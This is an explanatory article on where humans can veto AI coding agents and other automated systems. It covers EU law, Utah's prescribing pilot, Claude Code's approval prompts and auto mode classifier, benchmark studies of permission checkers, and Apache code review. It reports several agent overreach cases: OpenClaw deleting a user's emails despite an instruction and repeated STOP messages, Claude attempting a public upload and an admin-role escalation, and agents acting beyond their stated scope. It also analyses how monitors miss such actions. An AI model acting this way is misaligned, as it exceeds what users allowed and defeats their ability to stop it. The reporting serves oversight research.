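The ruling didn't ban credit scores. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

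Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the amendments would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the member states had dropped that proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament were still to come. The original article applies until those talks produce a law.

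### The AI Act's power to override or stop

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so both laws can cover a score like SCHUFA's. Neither law would normally cover an agent that fixes billing code.

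Two of the powers in Article 14 concern the veto. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

A person can disregard an output only before acting on it, override it with another decision before or after it takes effect, and reverse it only afterwards. Article 14 joins these options with "or" and sets no general order among them. A recruiter might review each rejection before it goes out or be able to reinstate candidates later, and a provider could argue that either arrangement gives the overseer the necessary control. The separate power to stop the system would halt the next batch of rejections without reinstating anyone.

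The rules limit how late human control can come. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. A provider would struggle to justify relying only on the power to reverse an output if the harm it causes is permanent. This is an argument about proportionality, however, so companies and regulators may well disagree about particular products.

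The Act requires human review before action for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, and lawmakers split off the AI Act amendments so that they could extend the deadlines in time, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) described in March. The Council adopted the amending regulation on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such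 as recruitment and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the physician's veto changes as the pilot goes on. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

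During the first stage, the physician can prevent harm by catching a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. If the physician is away, the patient waits, which is usually acceptable for acne.

In the second stage, the physician can detect a wrong prescription but can't stop it from being issued. How much harm the review still prevents depends on how soon it happens. A physician who reads the file that afternoon may be able to cancel the prescription before the patient collects it, which comes close to a reversal. A week later, the patient may have been using the cream for days, and the physician can only treat any reaction, which is a compensating action, and advise them to stop.

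The weekly sample is mostly useful for detecting patterns. If it covered one prescription in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, nine in ten wrong prescriptions would get no review. If the AI made the same mistake for five patients, the chance that at least one landed in the sample would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Finding one could lead the company to fix the fault for future patients and look for the others, but it would do little for a patient who had already finished the tube.

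Finding no errors in the first 100 cases would also be limited evidence of safety. If the AI chose wrongly for one patient in a hundred, the chance of no errors in the first 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, even if the reviewing physician missed nothing. The next 400 patients would then receive about four wrong prescriptions before anyone reviewed the decisions. The state further limits the damage by restricting the AI to a short list of topical treatments for every patient, including those whose files no physician opens.

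Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In a renewal, someone has made the original choice of drug, and the AI decides whether it is still suitable. This resembles the semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator has picked the target beforehand. Nolla's AI makes the first choice itself, from a list that people drew up. Renewals aren't obviously safer, though, because an earlier choice can go out of date when a patient's kidneys fail or they start another drug, and the list of renewable medications is much longer than Nolla's.

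### Where later reversal can replace prior approval

In some defensive roles, Directive 3000.09 allows an operator to leave the selection of targets to the weapon, provided the operator can halt it before it does unacceptable damage. The directive doesn't treat reversal afterward as a substitute, and no later remedy makes an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can replace a prior human decision with a later human review only if it can rely on a contract, a law or explicit consent. A lender with none of these can't make a fully automated refusal lawful by offering an appeal. The AI Act is the most permissive of the European rules here, since the power to reverse an output can form part of adequate oversight even if no human approves each output first. The exception is its rule on biometric matches, which requires two confirmations before anyone acts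 on a match.

Utah's pilot requires prior approval for the first 100 patients and allows later review for everyone after them, although much of what that review finds will be impossible to reverse. Zheng and colleagues' scale instead allows an agent to act without approval when its actions are reversible. A prescription for the 101st patient is no easier to undo than one for the 100th, but Utah relaxes the requirement because the AI has a longer record by then, which is a reason to expect fewer mistakes.

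## Approval before each action

The earliest point for a veto is before each command runs, and in theory this gives the engineer more control than any other arrangement. In the billing job, it also means the engineer has to answer about forty questions, most of them about harmless steps such as running a test, and notice the one that isn't harmless.

### From proposed command to execution

Suppose the billing agent wants to run the tests. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the request goes through these steps:

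1. The model requests a command, here `npm test`.
2. The harness compares the request with the permission rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule forces a question.
3. If no rule matches, the harness goes by the type of action. Reading a file in the project needs no approval, but for a shell command like this one the harness usually pauses and shows the user what the agent wants to do.
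4. The user answers yes or no. Another option, "Yes, and don't ask again", also covers similar requests later.
5. The harness runs the command or passes the refusal back to the model.

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a company can store its rules alongside its code so that every developer starts with the same ones. The wording of each rule matters. An allow rule for `npm test` covers one command, but one for anything that starts with `python` covers almost everything the computer can do, because the agent can write the program as well as run it.

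*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that to answer an approval prompt well, a developer has to judge both what the operation will do and whether it belongs to the task. The same command to delete a folder called `invoices-old` might clear out unneeded files or destroy the only copy of last year's records.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gives a good reason to ask for approval at this stage anyway: an action's effects may never appear in the resulting code. If the billing agent deletes a database table while looking for the fault, its pull request can still contain a neat three-line fix. An engineer who reviews only the pull request won't find out about the deletion.

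### Summer Yue's inbox

Telling an agent to ask before acting is a much weaker safeguard than having the harness enforce it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, learned this in February 2026 when the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted her emails without permission. She had been trying it on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

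She then pointed it at her real inbox. In her own account, which Willison reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent started deleting messages.

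Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent the agent four messages, starting by asking what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed its processes.

Yue's requirement for approval existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and nothing outside the model checked that the model followed it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A harness keeps its permission rules outside the conversation and applies them to each request, so compaction doesn't affect them. If such a rule had covered the delete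 command, the first deletion would have waited for Yue's answer. The weeks of good behaviour were also poor evidence that the model would keep following the instruction, because the test inbox was too small to cause the failure.

Claude Code has both kinds of boundary. If a user types "don't push", its automatic reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so this boundary too can be lost if compaction removes the message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule.

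### One dangerous command per tester

An approval gate in the harness guarantees that somebody gets the question, but not that they read it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A research vendor recruited the testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never executed. Anthropic also put the same commands through Claude Code's auto mode.

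The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 |

Judging by the bottom row, these testers would have added very little as a second check. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

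Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

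It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to real work. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits if customers agree to fewer approval prompts. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which reduces the risk of miscounting, but the test commands may still have suited the classifier, the model that reviews commands in auto mode. "Clearly dangerous" commands are presumably the easiest for it to identify.

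The setting probably made the humans look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would have improved their results. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the result also requires the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions, which Anthropic measured separately.

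Willison (2026) wrote the next day that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constant approval requests, though he noted it still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Human reviewers did much better in Yan's experiment, also from August 2026. In it, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and approved 94.1% of those the task required.

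Their choices depended on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

The two catch rates measure different things, since buying unrequested travel insurance is not like running a dangerous command, but differences in study design may also explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. People seem able to use a veto when the prompts are few, readable, and fairly often worth refusing. Coding prompts usually meet none of these conditions.

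### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic cites this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than permission prompts.

Reviewers may catch a bad decision more easily in a plan than in individual commands, because a plan comes once, near the start, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. In the billing job, a plan to "recalculate tax for all past invoices" would alarm an engineer who only wanted new bills fixed. If the same decision were spread over fifteen commands, it might not look wrong in any one of them.

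But the 39% covers plans rejected for any reason. Users may dislike the design or have thought of something else, and Claude Code words the option for refusing as "No, keep planning", which is closer to a request for another draft. Most commands are routine, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97% of them. To show that people catch more danger in plans than in commands, researchers would have to plant dangerous plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

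Reviewing larger units of work can wear reviewers down too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, although the typical pull request hadn't become smaller. Some of that change could be justified trust, but the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell in the same projects.

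Another possible remedy is to reduce the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each question, and finds that sending that person more actions can make the system less safe. The safest policy in the model escalates only some actions. But this result comes from a simulation built on scored actions, and whether it holds in practice depends on how quickly real people tire.

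Yan's results give the idea little support, at least over a short session. In one version of the experiment, a model approved the safe-looking actions and passed the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. People may also assume that a model has already filtered out the bad actions.

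Many developers have already reduced the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. So when a company says its developers approve each action, about half of them may have weakened that requirement.

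### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

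At that severity or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. Because the users were real developers working on their own projects, the comparison avoids the main weakness of the tester study.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged along with the harmful ones. The mode with the lower percentage could therefore have more harmful sessions. For example, if there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful ones, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be 72.

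Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review actions personally when changing important production systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious damage. Session length could bias the result in the opposite direction, since auto mode sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't causing a large increase in accidents, but I wouldn't treat the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 as a measure of how much safer it is.

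### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the automatic check. The user's permission rules still apply first, but auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let any code run. Reading files and making edits inside the project need no review, since the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands, network requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

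The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

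The second pass also lets more bad actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, and the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

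The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to argue for approval, and the results because they may contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier often can't tell what a command refers to. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

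Most blocks never reach the user, because the agent usually finds another route. Control comes back to the person in a few situations:

- An explicit ask rule matches the action.
- The classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in the session. Prompts then resume until the user approves one.
- The user opens the list of recently blocked actions and approves one for another try.

Auto mode began as a research preview for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a compromise between requiring approval for every file write and command and never asking. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and it has since become the default on the other plans too.

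One reason for the change was safety, since so many users were approving by reflex or switching the prompts off. Another was output, as users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, though early adopters may differ from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic aimed to show that auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a low standard, given what the average tester did. In March the company had conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August data don't contradict this, because the study didn't separate careful reviewers from careless ones.

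### When the request is vague

Outside researchers got much worse results from the same system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to clean up or restart things on shared computer systems. The requests are ordinary but leave room for error. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on.

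The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. In 51 of the 115, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they wrote the tasks to be hard at exactly this point. The unreviewed edits may also matter less in practice, because the benchmark represents cloud storage as a file in the project folder, so editing the file counts as deleting the stored data. On most real systems, editing a project file wouldn't delete stored data, although some companies do control live infrastructure through such files. The test used one model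 and the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help.

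The researchers found that 132 of these 143 actions counted as out of scope because of a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark's answer key said that the agent could act only on the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker. A human reviewer who had only the prompt would have missed these actions too, so the 81% partly reflects rules that users left unstated.

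When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so one sentence from the user at the start prevented more out-of-scope actions than any of the checkers did. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, and real instructions won't always be.

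Vague instructions also cause problems on other tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that when agents received underspecified requests, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, and it describes the agents as guessing in cases where they could have stopped. Auto mode may make this worse in one respect, because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

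Some of Codex's remaining misses came instead from its checker approving actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the scope stated, the checker gave that rating to 76 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually citing reversibility or small scale. Zheng and colleagues' scale similarly lets an action skip approval at A3 if someone can undo it, but here the checker made that exception by itself, against the user's stated limits.

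Cursor has a similar system, Auto-review, now the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

These figures show that Auto-review is convenient but not that it is safe, because a classifier that approved everything would interrupt nobody. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, plus invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no catch rate for either. So Cursor's numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's 89% or the 19% that AmPermBench implies.

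The AmPermBench follow-up does support one of Cursor's design choices, which is to let its classifier open project files before deciding, for instance to see what a script does. Yang and colleagues found that showing a checker the results of earlier commands didn't reduce misses when the scope was unstated, but cut them from 9% to 2% when it was stated. A checker needs information about both what the user permits and what the command will affect. Anthropic withholds some of the information about effects from its classifier to protect it from hostile text.

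### A veto held by a model

If a veto point is a place where a person can stop the agent, a command that only a classifier reviews doesn't have one. The command runs as soon as the classifier approves it, and the user sees it only if something goes wrong. On the ten-level scale, the person has moved from level 5 to level 7 or beyond, even though a refusal is still possible. Shajari's scale is more lenient because its A2 level accepts an outside confirmation equivalent to human approval, and a company could argue that an 89% catch rate is more than equivalent to 13.6%.

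That argument works for safety but not for control. A classifier may well prevent more damage than a tired engineer, but control also means that someone can refuse an action for a reason nobody wrote down, such as a colleague's remark at lunch that the billing database is being moved today. The classifier has no access to that remark. An engineer who approves everything without reading doesn't use it either, so how much control is lost by switching to a classifier depends on how attentive the engineer was.

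People still control a classifier indirectly, through its rules. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions on how to judge actions and interpret consent. Customers can adjust which systems the classifier treats as trusted, which kinds of action it blocks and which exceptions it allows. Administrators can impose settings on a whole company or turn auto mode off, and users can add their own rules.

Most of the decisions probably stay with the developer, because the defaults work without any setup and people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Yan tested this by asking 35 participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. This group blocked about 40% of all overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less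 than participants who were asked to approve each action individually. Anthropic's defaults at least settle the matter beforehand, but Anthropic chooses the rules.

Those terms can change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked by default. By November, its documentation listed pushes to any branch of the current project, including main, as allowed by default. Auto mode still blocks production deployments and the merging of pull requests that no human has approved. But an agent with the right access could push the billing fix to main without opening a pull request, unless the company's repository settings prevent it.

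## Review before code is merged

Long before AI agents wrote code, open-source projects had to decide whether a trusted programmer could make a change to the shared code before anyone else had reviewed it. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many such projects, has one policy that requires review first and another that allows review afterwards. Its volunteers live in different time zones and often have other jobs, so the policies also cover what happens when nobody replies.

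### Three votes, a veto or silence

Under Apache's review-then-commit policy, a programmer posts a proposed change and waits for approval before committing it. Committing a change means adding it to the shared code, so it corresponds to a merge. The change needs three votes in favour from people whose votes are binding, and none against. A vote in favour, written "+1", implies that the voter has personally tested the change. If too few people vote, the change is not committed.

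A vote against a change, written "-1", is a veto that nobody can override, even if everyone else wants the change. The objector must give a technical reason, such as a security hole or a loss of speed, or the veto is void. If the reason is in doubt, the project's management committee decides whether it is valid. This veto is stronger than a reviewer's objection on GitHub, where an administrator can usually merge the change anyway.

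Under commit-then-review, trusted programmers add their changes first and colleagues review them afterwards. According to the Apache Software Foundation's glossary, a veto of a change already in the code forces people to revert it. The glossary treats commit-then-review as a form of lazy consensus, the rule that "silence gives assent". Lazy consensus can also work in advance through an objection window, as when a programmer announces that a patch will go in after three days unless someone objects. The foundation bars such windows for code changes in projects that follow review-then-commit, because they would make the three votes required there pointless.

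An Apache objector therefore has the same formal power before and after a commit, but a late objection is more disruptive because colleagues may have built on the change. The glossary also warns that commit-then-review may let more bugs through.

The Apache HTTP Server Project, which makes a widely used web server, also keeps a vetoed change out of public releases until the objector withdraws the veto. Its programmers must reverse the change unless they can fix the problem immediately. A bad change can therefore inconvenience other programmers for days without reaching anyone who runs the released software.

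### Changing the policy

The web server project uses both policies. Programmers may commit ordinary fixes to the version under active development without asking, but they must discuss new features and large overhauls first. They need agreement before changing older versions.

Van Dinter's *The Different Development Modes* describes another Apache project, whose team used commit-then-review until a release approached, then switched to review-then-commit for all but trivial patches. A patch's author could cast one of the three required votes, so only two other people had to approve it.

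Apache Geronimo, which makes software for running Java applications, had followed a review-then-commit policy for some time when members began arguing for a return to the looser commit-then-review policy. The project's *Commit-Then-Review (CTR) Comeback Policy* records that the discussion started more than once before the committee's chair, Ken Coar, formally proposed the change in August 2006.

At Apache Fluo, a data-processing project, practice had drifted from the official definition of "review-then-commit". A developer named Christopher pointed out on the project's mailing list that the term there meant that one other person had looked at the change and had no objection. He also worried that the project had too few active reviewers and that work could stall. He raised the option of allowing commits before review and only encouraging earlier review, as a related project did.

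### What Apache's reviewers did

Rigby, German and Storey examined the web server's email archives in *Open source software peer review practices* (2008). *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) followed up on that study and added five more projects. Between 1996 and 2005, 74% of roughly 4,600 patches posted to the web server project received a reply, compared with 8% of roughly 32,000 commits.

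Developers on these projects normally replied to a commit only when they had something to add, so a reply usually meant that someone had found a possible problem. The archive doesn't show how many of the other 92% of commits a colleague read and found acceptable. The number of these reviews rose and fell with the number of commits, which Rigby and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers kept up, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers read a small, fixed share of commits every month.

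In the projects that reviewed after committing, the typical first reply arrived two to four hours after the commit, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up after more than a week. At Apache, reviews after a commit took about 37% less time than reviews before one, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the number of reviewers. The study counted the issues people raised but not the bugs they missed, so it can't confirm or refute the glossary's warning.

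Commit-then-review may not work as well for agents as it did for Apache's committers, who had earned commit access over months of good work. The busiest reviewers took part in 72% of the web server's post-commit reviews. The arrangement depended on a small group of experts reading roughly nine commits a day.

### The billing fix from branch to deployment

A pull request with a required reviewer is a smaller version of review-then-commit. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the rule at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team that makes credit-analysis software. A change needs one approval from an account other than the author's and must pass the automated tests.

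Under that rule, the agent fixing the double sales tax would first make a branch, a separate copy of the code where its edits affect nobody else. It would then edit the billing program, run the tests and open a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes much the same routine for GitHub's own agent, which opens the pull request, pushes its changes and asks for a review. After that, the agent revises the code only if someone with permission to edit the project addresses it by name, so colleagues can discuss the change without setting off new edits.

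| Stage the work has reached | What the agent has already been able to do | What a refusal still protects |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Read the code and run commands | Everything outside the workspace, if the sandbox holds |
| Automated tests | Run its new code on the company's test machines, sometimes near passwords | The main code and the live service |
| Pull request under review | Show its changes to everyone with access to the project, and revise them | The main code and the live service |
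| Merge | Change the code that colleagues build on | Customers' bills, if deployment is a separate step |
| Deployment | Change what customers pay | Later bills, once someone restores the old program |

Merging and deployment are not always separate steps. At Bashi AI, anything merged into the production branch goes live automatically, so approving the merge also approves the deployment.

An approval also has to cover the version that is merged. If the engineer approves the billing fix and the agent then pushes another edit, the engineer hasn't approved that edit. Bashi AI's settings cancel the approval when this happens. In just under three weeks they cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests merged in that time, excluding a bot's routine updates. Many of the later edits only brought a branch up to date, and one engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged fix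 again took "close to zero effort".

GitHub's approval button has no option for conditional approval. In October 2026 the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. At Apache, the engineer could have voted -1 until the fix arrived. On GitHub, the nearest equivalent is to request changes instead of approving.

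### Why merge review outlasts command prompts

Many teams that have stopped approving commands still review pull requests. Anthropic gives the example of Adobe's merchandising platform team, which keeps prices and promotions accurate on Adobe.com in more than 90 countries. The team's agents build and check the pages in auto mode, and engineers receive finished pull requests.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, works in a similar way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Nuro's engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping permission checks altogether too dangerous. Kai Zhou, a software engineer at Nuro, had begun building his own filter, which approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. He now runs three or four sessions at once, and one agent he started at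 10 pm worked until 5 am and left three pull requests.

The overnight run shows the main advantage of leaving review until the merge. If the agent had needed permission for a command at 10:15 pm, it might have done nothing until morning. A finished pull request can wait for hours without much harm, because the main code hasn't changed. The engineer also gets to judge each change as a whole, with its test results, and makes three decisions instead of hundreds.

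Zhou makes an exception for work that touches other teams. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, Zhou checks the review before it goes out. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Both have given up vetoes over steps inside the workspace but kept a veto over work that reaches other people.

Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they are better evidence of how some teams work than of how safe the arrangement is. They don't include how many pull requests the engineers reject or how many faults they miss.

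### What the pull request leaves out

A reviewer sees the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Serious damage that an agent does during a run may not appear in the diff, as in the earlier example of a deleted database table.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and to delete others, which would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. If these actions had gone through, refusing a later merge would not have made the report private again or recovered the interrupted training.

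eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports a similar case, attributing a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, which deleted and recreated an entire environment. According to GeekWire, Amazon issued an unusually pointed public rebuttal of a Financial Times report that its AI tools had caused at least two cloud outages. If eWeek's description is right, the harm came from an action on a running system, which a rule about merging code would not have covered.

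A company that relies on merge review therefore also needs a control over the agent's run, such as a sandbox, a classifier or passwords that give limited access. Nuro's engineers use auto mode and also block the most dangerous commands outright.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Most field studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset of public GitHub projects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five agents, and it later grew to 932,791. Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks). According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so averages across all agents mostly reflect Codex. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and current agents are much more capable.

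#### Who reviewed them

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no review. AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so by the paper's counts, a human reviewer took part in about 16% of all the pull requests.

Some of the other 84% may still have been read. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that when a developer uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request appears under the developer's account. If the developer reads the change and merges it without comment, the record shows no review.

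The gap between agents and people also nearly disappears within the same projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, with a human reviewer taking part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Much of the human involvement was steering the agent, which may improve the code but isn't an independent check of it.

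#### How many got through

Projects merged 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests and 82.8% of people's, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
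| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

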